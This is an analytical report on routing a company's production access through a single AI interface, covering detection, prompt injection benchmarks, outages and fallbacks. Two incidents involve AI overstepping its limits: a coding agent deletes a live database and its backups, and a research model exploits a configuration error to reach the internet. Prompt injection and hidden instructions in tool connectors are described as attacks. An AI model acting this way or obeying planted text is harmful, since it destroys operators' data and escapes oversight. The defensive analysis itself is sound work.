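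To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Facade detected some of this activity with a false-alarm rate below 0.01% but missed most of it. If analysts had checked one event in 10,000, they would have found almost 10% of the events in a simulated attack on a hardware product. If the detector in the table caught only 10% of malicious actions at the 0.01% rate, it would produce one real alert and 100 false ones, and the share of alerts that are real would be back to about 1%.

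Kantchelian and colleagues accept this tradeoff because a single detected event can start an investigation that uncovers the rest. Checking one event in 10,000 would still mean thousands of checks a day at Google, so they also ranked employees by their combined suspicious activity. Ten checks a day were then enough to find three or four of the 15 attackers in a company of more than 100,000 people.

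Operators are a harder case than the employees in this test. Facade cannot detect a harmful action that looks like the person's everyday work, and an operator's everyday work includes copying databases and changing permissions. It also does not cover AI agents or service accounts, which have no meetings or colleagues to compare. A detector of this kind would therefore depend on the executor forwarding the operator's identity. Kantchelian and colleagues also have not solved how to handle one-off typed commands, because these lack a stable name for the resource involved. The interface might help with these commands, since it turns each request into a named operation on a named system.

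Google runs Facade on logs from many separate services, without sending all access through one AI. The example company could likewise collect the logs of its 36 paths in one place and keep every path open. It would gain much of the monitoring benefit without becoming dependent on the interface. It would still lack a checkable reason for each action, and its shell sessions would be as hard to audit as before.

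### What Google's figures measure

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages, a figure that concerns mistakes more than attacks. Czapiński and Wolafka describe engineers who type the wrong cluster name, paste a command into the wrong window, or write a quick script to delete old data with a faulty wildcard that applies it to every machine.

To get the figure, Google set criteria for the outages that the programme might affect, applied them to a sample of the reports engineers write after an outage, and extrapolated to the rest. The slides call the sample statistically relevant but give neither its size nor the criteria. It is also unclear what the 13% is a share of, because the slides refer to outages "in scope" while Google's later account refers to all the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka add that the savings were significantly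 higher than the cost of adopting the programme.

The estimate dates from 2019, before AI agents did this kind of work, and it covers automation and safety checks as well as proxies. It supports having a policy gate and an executor, but it isn't evidence for or against putting a language model in front of them. The model might catch a mistyped cluster name by asking what the engineer meant, but it might also choose the wrong cluster itself.

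A small company may also have less to gain. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is then less than 1.4% in a team of 14, but more than 75% among 1,400 engineers running 100 services. By the same calculation, it is about 4% for the example company's 40 operators.

Google's more recent figures concern AI directly, but they measure something else. One tool gives the engineer on call a likely cause for an incident and suggests how to check it. It reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10% in a controlled comparison. Another tool builds a dashboard for each incident from monitoring data, similar past incidents and written procedures. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with a reduction of roughly 44% for "supported incidents", but they don't explain how they measured the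 reduction or how those incidents differ from others.

Both reductions come mainly from helping engineers find the cause faster. They did not have to give up their own access to get that help, and the example company could add a read-only assistant while keeping all 36 paths. The time saved is a good reason to use AI in operations, but it shouldn't count as a saving from consolidation.

None of these figures compares a company's incidents before and after it closed its separate access paths. The example company could make that comparison if it started recording early enough. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how many people hold direct production access and how often they use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. The company should also record outages caused by operator mistakes, the time operators spend waiting for the interface, and each time they cannot reach a system they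 need to repair.

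## When the interface is deceived, mistaken or taken over

Once the example company has closed its 36 access paths, attackers will concentrate on the interface. An outsider can plant text in a log or ticket that the AI will read, and an insider can mislead the AI in an ordinary request. An attacker can also steal the interface's credentials or tamper with its software. Even without an attack, the AI can do serious damage by mistake.

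The policy gate can still block something harmful that the model proposes because of planted text or a mistake, but an attacker who controls the executor can bypass the gate.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the output file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

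The code that wrote the output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when Tymshare later gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given file. Making it check for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files too.

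Hardy favoured *capabilities*. A capability identifies one object and carries permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not hand one over.

The example company's executor works in a similar way when it restarts one named replica with Priya's rights. The language model is harder to fix. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such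 separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from Priya or from a stranger's ticket.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

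If the company applied this rule strictly, the interface would be almost useless during an incident. Web server logs contain text that visitors sent, so a model that had read them would have only a stranger's privileges and couldn't restart anything. The company could get part of the rule's benefit by using two models. One would read the logs and fill in a fixed form with entries such as "replica 2, out of memory". The other would see only Priya's request and the form, and would propose the actions. An attacker could still cause a false finding, but couldn't pass the second model a paragraph of instructions. Shlegeris suggests a similar precaution for AI investigators, which often don't need to see any text that the suspicious process could choose freely.

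### How far prompt injection is solved

David C thinks prompt injection may never be solved, at least not in the way that developers solved the database attack. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compared the most effective attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people. One example, which looks like a routine email about a company restructuring, worked 50% of the time in testing. Filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss such attacks, because they would have to recognise a lie without knowing the context. OpenAI recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can give.

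Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen sharply. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, government AI institutes in the UK and US, and other developers. In its 28 scenarios, attackers plant text meant to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or send money. Anthropic selected the 1,130 attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that worked across many models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included some.

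Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their methods. For models that reason before acting, the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
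| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Successful attacks are heavily concentrated in a few scenarios. In the computer tests, Opus 5 failed in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.54% chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario would break about nine of them. Most tasks therefore seem to withstand many attempts. The example company's risk depends on whether its routine tasks include one of the few that don't, which it can't learn from an average rate.

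The software around the model also made a large difference. In the browser tests, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and never with them. The safeguards inspect incoming text and separately block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. This supports putting a gate after the model, although the tests made only ten attempts per scenario.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in the adaptive coding and computer tests, but resisted attacks less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. A company that saves money by using a small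 model to read logs may be exposing its weaker model to the most hostile text.

None of these tests used an interface that administers live systems for 40 operators. The newest models resist known kinds of attack much better than their predecessors, but the rates don't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed at a particular company in a year.

### Insiders get few attempts, outsiders may get many

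The risk of being caught gives insiders a reason not to experiment with tricking the AI. In the Redwood Research post, Shlegeris argues that even if an insider's hundredth attempt would have worked, the company is safe if it catches and fires that person on the first. Insiders can practise at home only on public models, which don't have the company's own defences.

The argument depends on how often the company notices a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working. If each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the insider, the insider has about a 2% chance of succeeding before getting caught. That rises to about 50% if each failure has only a 1% chance of exposing them.

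An insider also gains little by deceiving a well-built interface, because the executor acts with the requester's rights. A database administrator, for example, can't use the model to damage a network device. The administrator can still damage databases with requests that look routine, and the company depends on the colleague who approves those requests to catch them.

Outsiders can keep trying because the company can't fire them. Someone who plants text through support tickets can open a new account after each failure, and a visitor to a public website can add text to its logs without any account. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Outsiders also don't see the AI's reply, which makes it harder to improve an attack. But Anthropic also warns that one planted text can compromise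 any agent that reads it, so an attacker doesn't have to pick a target in advance.

Repeated attempts help attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 63% with 100 attempts. Anthropic used a different benchmark for Opus 5, so these figures can't show how much the models have improved.

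Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a newer test by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They trained small models to check whether each action served the user's request before it was carried out. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them with an unprotected model, so the 10% figure applies to tasks already known to be vulnerable.

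The same researchers found that training on more attacks doesn't necessarily produce a safer model. In the worst result for a model trained on 7,132 successful attacks, 47.5% of new attacks succeeded, compared with 27.5% for a model trained on 4,282. They attribute the difference at least partly to the larger set containing many rewordings of the same few tricks. The example company should therefore put little weight on a supplier's claim to have tested thousands of attacks.

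A filter can also fail by blocking too much. One that discarded every suspicious document stopped slightly more attacks than the researchers' method did, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its real tasks while under attack. An outsider who can't control the interface might still plant text that causes such a filter to discard a log the operator needs.

The company can give an outsider fewer attempts by treating failed actions as warnings. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failures may reveal it early. If Priya asks only for a restart but a ticket leads the model to propose an export, the mismatch is a much stronger sign of an attack than an ordinary refusal. Staff can then block the account that sent the ticket and search for similar text elsewhere. Shlegeris's argument holds for outsiders only to the extent that the company does this quickly.

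### Stolen credentials and tampered software

An attacker who steals the right credential can get in without deceiving anyone. In December 2024, the US Treasury told the Senate Banking Committee about such a breach at BeyondTrust, a company whose cloud service let support staff work remotely on Treasury employees' computers. Attackers had used a stolen BeyondTrust key to override the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and gain access to unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese state.

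Like the interface, the breached service was a central tool that gave access to many machines, though the breach did not involve AI. The breach also shows that the critical key may belong to a supplier. If the example company rents its interface, it should ask which of the supplier's keys could open its 12 systems. A stolen supplier key would not be enough to open a system that also requires a token signed by the company's own login service.

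Attackers can also get in through the components that connect the AI to its tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the connectors it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained hidden instructions for the AI and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Of the suspicious "skills", which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task, 26% contained hidden instructions and none ran code when installed or loaded. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common bad components are overall.

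A security check that looks only for malicious code could miss instructions hidden in a connector's description. These may also be more dangerous than text in a ticket, because the model may read the description every time it handles a request. The study found that 67% of connectors ran on the publisher's machines, where customers couldn't verify the code. The example company would do better to run its connectors itself and review their descriptions as well as their code before each update.

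### An honest error at PocketOS

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* describes the incident, relying mainly on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an API token (a credential that lets software give commands to a service). Railway's system required no confirmation, and a single command deleted the volume and the backups stored on it in nine seconds.

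When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model's account of its own mistake is not reliable evidence of what caused it, but the facts about the command and the token don't depend on that account.

Railway later recovered the data. Customers who deleted data through its website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those as well.

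The PocketOS incident was an error by an agent whose token gave it far more authority than its task required. PocketOS had not routed its operators' access through one AI, so this was not a failure of a consolidated interface. In the example company's interface, the same mistaken proposal would have to pass a gate, which could refuse any deletion outside the test environment. A human approver might help less, because a tired colleague will probably approve a request labelled "delete test volume". The approval screen therefore has to show what a dry run found, including the live database and its backups.

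A consolidated interface could also make such an error worse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that the speed and scale of AI can make a failure spread faster and further than a human operator's would. The PocketOS agent destroyed one volume, but an executor with standing access to 12 systems could act on the same wrong assumption in all of them before anyone read the first alert.

### Comparing the expected losses

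The company can compare the two arrangements with some arithmetic. All the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose each of the 36 paths has a 1% chance per year of a breach, and each breach costs the company one system. The expected loss is 36 × 0.01 = 0.36 systems a year. (Counting a system only once if attackers breach it by two paths gives 0.356.)

If a breach of the interface exposes all 12 systems and has probability *p* in a year, the expected loss is 12*p*. The two arrangements break even when 12*p* = 0.36, or *p* = 3%. If containment limits each breach to three systems, they break even when 3*p* = 0.36, or *p* = 12%, so the company can tolerate an interface that is breached four times as often.

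Equal expected losses can hide very different risks.

| Arrangement | Chance of any loss in a year | Expected systems lost | Chance of losing 3 or more | Chance of losing all 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 independent paths, 1% each | 30% | 0.36 | 0.5% | practically zero |
| Interface exposing 12 systems, 3% | 3% | 0.36 | 3% | 3% |
| Interface exposing 3 systems, 12% | 12% | 0.36 | 12% | zero, if containment holds |

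With the old paths, the company would lose something in about three years out of ten, but almost never more than two systems. With the uncontained interface, it would usually lose nothing, but over ten years it would have about a 26% chance of losing everything at least once.

Losing all 12 systems at once is also likely to be worse than 12 separate losses, because the company has much less left to rebuild with. A company that loses only a database can rebuild it using its remaining servers, network and staff. If the company considers a total loss as bad as 24 single-system losses, the break-even chance for the uncontained interface falls from 3% to 1.5%.

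This table understates the old arrangement's risk because it treats the access paths as independent, although most of them may share one company login. Suppose there is an additional 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over the login service and reaches all 12 systems. This adds 0.12 to the old arrangement's expected loss and raises its chance of total loss from practically zero to 1%.

This does not count entirely in the interface's favour, because the interface relies on the login service too. An attacker who controls that service can pose as both Priya and the colleague who approves her request, so both arrangements carry the extra 1%. The interface still breaks even when its own risks come to 3%, but the chance of total loss is now about 4% with the interface and 1% without it, a much smaller relative difference than before.

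Attackers can also move from one system to the next. If each breach of an old path compromised two systems on average, the expected loss would be about 0.72 systems and the break-even chance for the uncontained interface would be 6%. So the comparison depends heavily on facts the company can investigate, such as which systems share passwords or can connect to each other. The yearly chance of a breach is harder to find out. It can't be taken from the prompt injection rates alone, because it also depends on how often people attack, what the gate stops and how well the company protects its keys.

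### Keeping a breach small

The company could enforce the three-system limit assumed in the calculation by splitting the executor into four, each running on its own machine and holding credentials for only three systems. An attacker who captured one executor could then use it against three systems at most. It would make sense to put a database and its backups under different executors, so that capturing one wouldn't let an attacker destroy both.

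Partitioning works less well against other attacks. All four executors may take instructions from the same model and gate, and a bad software update could reach them all in one night. The company can update one group first and wait before updating the others, but this leaves some of them with known flaws for longer. It can also run a separate gate for each group. If the groups share a gate, the company should use the 12-system figure for a breach of that gate.

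Limiting each request to the requester's rights and using short-lived credentials reduce what an attacker can do within a group. Someone who copies a ten-minute token can use it for at most ten minutes, whereas a stolen key to a permanent administrator account works until somebody notices the theft. Short expiry helps less if the attacker controls the executor, because the executor receives a fresh token with every new request.

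Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google also sets rate limits specific to agents and uses automatic *circuit breakers* to prevent runaway loops. Google also requires that no infrastructure tool be able to take down production by itself, whoever is using it. For example, the software that moves traffic away from a group of machines first checks that enough capacity remains elsewhere.

Suppose the example company's target systems together allow one destructive action every ten minutes. An attacker would then need 110 minutes to damage all 12, which would give staff time to notice. The limit must be enforced outside the executor, since an attacker who controlled the executor could remove a limit enforced there. A limit this strict could delay operators who need to perform many restarts during a large outage, so the company would need different limits for different actions.

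For irreversible actions, a delay works better than a rate limit. A rate limit would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent needed only one command to delete it. The company could keep deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does, and store backups where the executor has no permission to delete them. A fully compromised interface could then still cause an outage, but not permanent data loss.

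### Stopping the interface before people take over

Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. Withdrawing that permission may be enough if the AI is making mistakes, because it can still investigate and propose remedies while people decide what to do. If the company suspects an intruder, it should block all agent actions, since the intruder may be able to forge approvals or alter what the approver sees.

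The button is part of Actus, Google's actuation layer, so it doesn't rely on the model to obey an instruction to stop. The example company would put its button in the executor. But if an attacker controls the executor, a stop command sent to it may do nothing. Staff therefore also need a way to make the 12 target systems reject the executor without using the interface, for example by cancelling the executor's credentials and blocking its network connections.

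Staff should shut down the interface before they start repairs. If it is still running, an intruder who controls it can watch the repairs, undo them or capture any new credentials that staff enter. An interface that is merely mistaken can cause trouble too. Suppose Priya moves traffic away from a damaged replica. The AI mistakes the idle replica for a fault and proposes moving the traffic back. If the gate allows such moves without approval, Priya may spend the night working against the AI without knowing it.

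The order is therefore to block new actions, cancel the executor's access, and then check each target system for work still in progress, because cancelling a login doesn't necessarily end a job that has already started. An intruder may also have scheduled a job for later or created a new account, both of which would work without the interface.

Stopping the interface partway through a task can also cause problems. If it has moved traffic off replica 2 but has not yet restarted that replica, a sudden stop leaves the payments service running on one replica. The executor's log should show which step it had reached, and staff need a copy that an intruder could not have edited. They may have to finish the restart by hand, on systems that no longer accept their ordinary logins.

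## When the interface is unavailable

Operators can lose the interface without any attack. If it goes down, the 12 target systems still reject the operators' own logins, so one fault stops all 40 people from working, even on healthy systems.

### What one request depends on

Priya's restart goes through only if six parts are working at the same time: the network, which carries her request; the login service, which confirms who she is; the gateway, the program that receives the request and passes it on; the model; the policy gate; and the executor. If the parts fail independently, multiplying their *availabilities* (the share of time each one works) gives the share of time the whole chain works.

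Suppose the network is available 99.95% of the time, the login service 99.99% and the gateway 99.95%. Multiplying these gives about 99.89%, or about 10 hours of downtime a year. Adding a model service at 99.5% raises this to about 53 hours, and including the gate and executor at 99.95% each raises it to about 62. The model service alone is down for about 44 hours, so a more reliable login service would hardly help.

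The 99.5% is close to some published figures. Anthropic (2026) put the uptime of its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models, at 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August. On 10 June, it gave a figure of 99.17%. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs for December 2025 to March 2026.

| Model service | Availability | Yearly downtime of network, login, gateway and model |
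| --- | --- | --- |
| No model in the chain | – | 10 hours |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 11 hours |
| Illustrative figure | 99.5% | 53 hours |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 57 hours |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 82 hours |

The table doesn't show which supplier is more reliable, because the periods differ and the companies may count failures differently. OpenAI averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and warns that availability may differ for individual customers. A few months of data are also not enough to estimate a year's downtime reliably. Anthropic's two figures, only 11 weeks apart, imply yearly downtime that differs by 25 hours.

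### Why the yearly average misleads

Fifty-three hours of downtime a year would be tolerable if they fell at random, since most would pass while nothing else was wrong. Suppose the example company has 20 hours of serious incidents a year. If the interface failed at random, operators would expect to lose it for about seven minutes of those 20 hours.

But the interface may run on some of the systems it administers. Suppose it needs three of the 12: the router that carries its traffic, the server that looks up network addresses, and the database that stores pending requests. If serious incidents are spread evenly across the 12 systems, a quarter of them will disable the interface too. Operators would then be without it for five of the 20 hours, about 40 times as long as before. The yearly average could stay the same, because the five hours could be part of the 53.

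### Repair tools that needed the broken system

Facebook, now Meta, lost access to its own data centres on 4 October 2021. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that joins those data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity cut all its connections. An audit tool should have stopped the command but failed because of a bug.

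A precaution at Facebook's smaller sites then made the outage worse. These sites run servers for DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses. If the servers can't reach the data centres, they stop announcing the routes that the rest of the internet uses to reach them, because the most likely explanation is a bad connection at that site. This time the whole backbone was down, so all the sites stopped announcing their routes at once. Nobody could reach Facebook's DNS servers, although they were still running.

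Facebook's engineers couldn't connect over the normal network, and the backup, out-of-band network was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages, according to Facebook. The company had to send people to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down and the routers were hard to modify even in person. Richard (2022) reports in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours.

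Facebook argues in its account that the daily protection from its security measures is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for a company that owns its buildings, but the example company rents some of its machines from a cloud provider, and its operators can't drive to those machines and plug in a cable.

The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a longer outage on 8 July 2022, when more than 12 million customers lost service for up to 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review published by Canada's telecoms regulator, found that staff had deleted a filter from some routers while tidying their configuration. Routing information then flooded the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes.

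An automatic check had failed at Rogers too. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers had at first rated as high risk. Because the earlier phases had gone well, an algorithm lowered the rating to low, and staff no longer had to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from higher up. A policy gate that relaxes after a run of successes could fail in the same way, since a successful restart is little evidence that a later change to a router will be safe.

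The network that Rogers used to manage its routers ran over the core that had failed, so staff working remotely couldn't reach the broken equipment. Their phones ran on it as well, and Rogers had to send out SIM cards from competitors before its staff could talk to each other properly. They had no error logs from the failed routers at first, and they didn't know which of the several changes they had made that night to undo. It took them about 14 hours to find the cause.

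The example company could have the same problem with its new central log. Operators now look in that one place to find out what changed just before a failure, and if they can only read the log through the interface, they lose access to it when the interface is unavailable.

Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had two outages within three weeks in late 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The software that handles customer traffic had a limit of 200 entries for that file and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software failed.

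Cloudflare Access, the company's product for logging in to internal applications, depended on the same software. Most people who tried to log in got an error until engineers set up a bypass at 13:05, more than an hour and a half into the outage. People who had already logged in kept their access. Customers also had trouble logging in to the dashboard where they change their Cloudflare settings, because its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was down. Any customers who wanted to route their traffic around Cloudflare needed Cloudflare to be working before they could log in to do it.

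After engineers replaced the bad file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the service, and dashboard logins failed again from 14:40 to 15:30. The 40 operators could cause a smaller overload if they all resubmit their requests when the interface comes back.

The cause was also hard to recognise. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes, and for a while some versions were good, so the network kept recovering and failing. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also went down. Some of the team suspected an attack. Operators who lose the interface will face the same uncertainty, which matters because an intrusion calls for shutting the executor out before any repairs.

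The outage on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explains that staff had used a kill switch to turn off some test rules. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to that type of rule, and doing so triggered an error that had been in the code for years. The example company's emergency stop could fail in the same way if staff have tried it only on restarts and then need it to halt a database migration.

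Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both outages, the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Circular dependencies caused further delay in some cases, because internal systems went down along with the network. Cloudflare has since made redesigning its emergency access a top priority.

### Outages, suspensions and refusals at the model's supplier

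None of those companies had put a language model between its engineers and its systems. A model adds new ways to fail, the simplest being an ordinary outage at the supplier. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records that the company's chat app, developer console, API and coding tool all had problems for 35 minutes on 4 February. An operator who lost an interface built on Claude and turned to the Claude app for advice might have found it wasn't working either.

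A supplier can also withdraw a model with almost no notice. On 12 June 2026 at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for every customer. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, got his last answer at 9:58 pm Eastern time and then an error. Customers lost access less than five hours after Anthropic received the order.

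The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that this did not justify a recall because other available models could find the same software flaws. It restored access on 1 July, after about 18 days. Whichever side was right, a customer whose interface was built on Fable 5 could not have shortened the dispute.

The suspension also shows that an uptime figure may not count the loss of a single model. All 18 days fall within the 90 days for which Anthropic reported 99.46% uptime, which allows only about 12 hours of downtime. The API was up and other models were available, but a company that could use only Fable 5 would have had about 80% availability over those 90 days.

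OpenAI paused its own use of models in September 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and "internal inference" (running the models inside the company) on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

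An outside customer would probably not have noticed the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during an earlier pause in the summer. But Shlegeris proposed trust displacement specifically for AI companies. An AI company that had put its own newest model in charge of operator access would have had to lock its operators out for 11 days or exempt from the pause an agent with power over its live systems, just when it had reason to distrust such agents. After the summer incident, OpenAI had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code, and an operator interface has to execute code to be useful.

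The model may also refuse work while it is running normally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

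Operators are likely to meet such refusals when they most need answers. After a break-in, Priya may need to ask how the intruder got into one database and whether the others have the same flaw. An attacker would ask much the same questions, so refusals could be common during a security incident even if they are rare over a year.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Operators still get an answer, but from a model their company may never have tested for this job. Opus 4.8 also resists prompt injection much less well than newer models. An attacker might plant attack code in a log to trigger the classifier and get the request moved to the older model.

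A new version can cause trouble even if it is better than the old one. For a company that tested Fable 5 on 10 June and resumed using it on 1 July, the model name was the same but the classifier had changed, so the test results were out of date. A new model might also write a replica's full network address where the old one wrote "payments replica 2". If the gate recognises only the short name, it will refuse every proposal, even though all six parts are working.

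As long as the supplier keeps the current version available, the company can reduce this risk by staying on it and running a standard set of requests against the next version before switching. It should also measure the share of legitimate requests that operators complete, because refusals and naming mismatches don't show up as downtime.

### How much a second model helps

Keeping a second model ready would nearly eliminate downtime caused by the model, provided the two services fail independently. If each is down 0.5% of the time, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

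That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two services fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of each service's failures are common-cause failures that hit both. These failures alone take both services down for 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.05% of the time. The remaining failures coincide by chance for another 0.0045 × 0.0045, or about 0.002%. Joint downtime is now about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times the figure for independent failures.

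| Share of failures that hit both services | Time with both down in a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

At 10%, the shared failures make up 96% of the joint downtime, so the company gains more from removing a shared cause than from finding two slightly better models. The 10% is illustrative. The real figure should be higher for two models from one supplier than for models from two suppliers, but a few published incidents aren't enough to estimate it.

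Those incidents include both kinds of failure. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reported trouble with a single model, which another Claude model could probably have replaced. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026) reported a problem that might also have affected a second Claude model. During the Fable 5 suspension, Opus 4.8 remained available, and the error message Willison received recommended it.

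A model from another supplier would avoid more of these causes. But both suppliers may rent machines from the same cloud company or be subject to the same government order. If one large supplier fails, many of its customers may switch to the other within minutes and overload it. At the example company, requests to both models leave through the same internet connection, and a single expired certificate could cut off both.

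Cloudflare's outages are a useful comparison because the company was running an old and a new version of its traffic software side by side. The December error affected only the old version, because the new one is written in a programming language that prevents that type of mistake. In November, both versions read the same bad file. The new version returned errors, while the old one stayed up but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that block bots turned away real people.

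Running different software thus protected Cloudflare against a bug in one version, but not against bad data sent to both. Two models that read the same misleading log could similarly propose the same wrong repair. A flawed backup can still be worth having. The bypass that Cloudflare's engineers set up at 13:05 reduced the damage, even though it used an older version of the traffic software that also had the problem.

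For the example company, adding a second model that shares 10% of the first model's failures would cut the combined yearly downtime of the network, login service, gateway and model from about 53 hours to about 14. About 10 of those 14 hours come from the network, login service and gateway, which both models depend on.

The company could do slightly better without buying a second model. The gate already works from a fixed list of operations, so when the model is down, Priya could pick "restart replica" from a form and fill in the name herself, much as Google's engineers use their proxies. Her request would no longer depend on the model, which brings the total down to about 10 hours, and it would still go through the gate and any required approval. The form also works when the supplier suspends a model or the model refuses a request. It would be slower for an unfamiliar fault, and it is limited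 to the operations on the list.

### Failing closed and failing open

A second model and a form are useless if the gate stops working, so the company has to decide in advance what happens then. An interface that *fails closed* carries out no actions until the gate works again, while one that *fails open* lets actions through unchecked.

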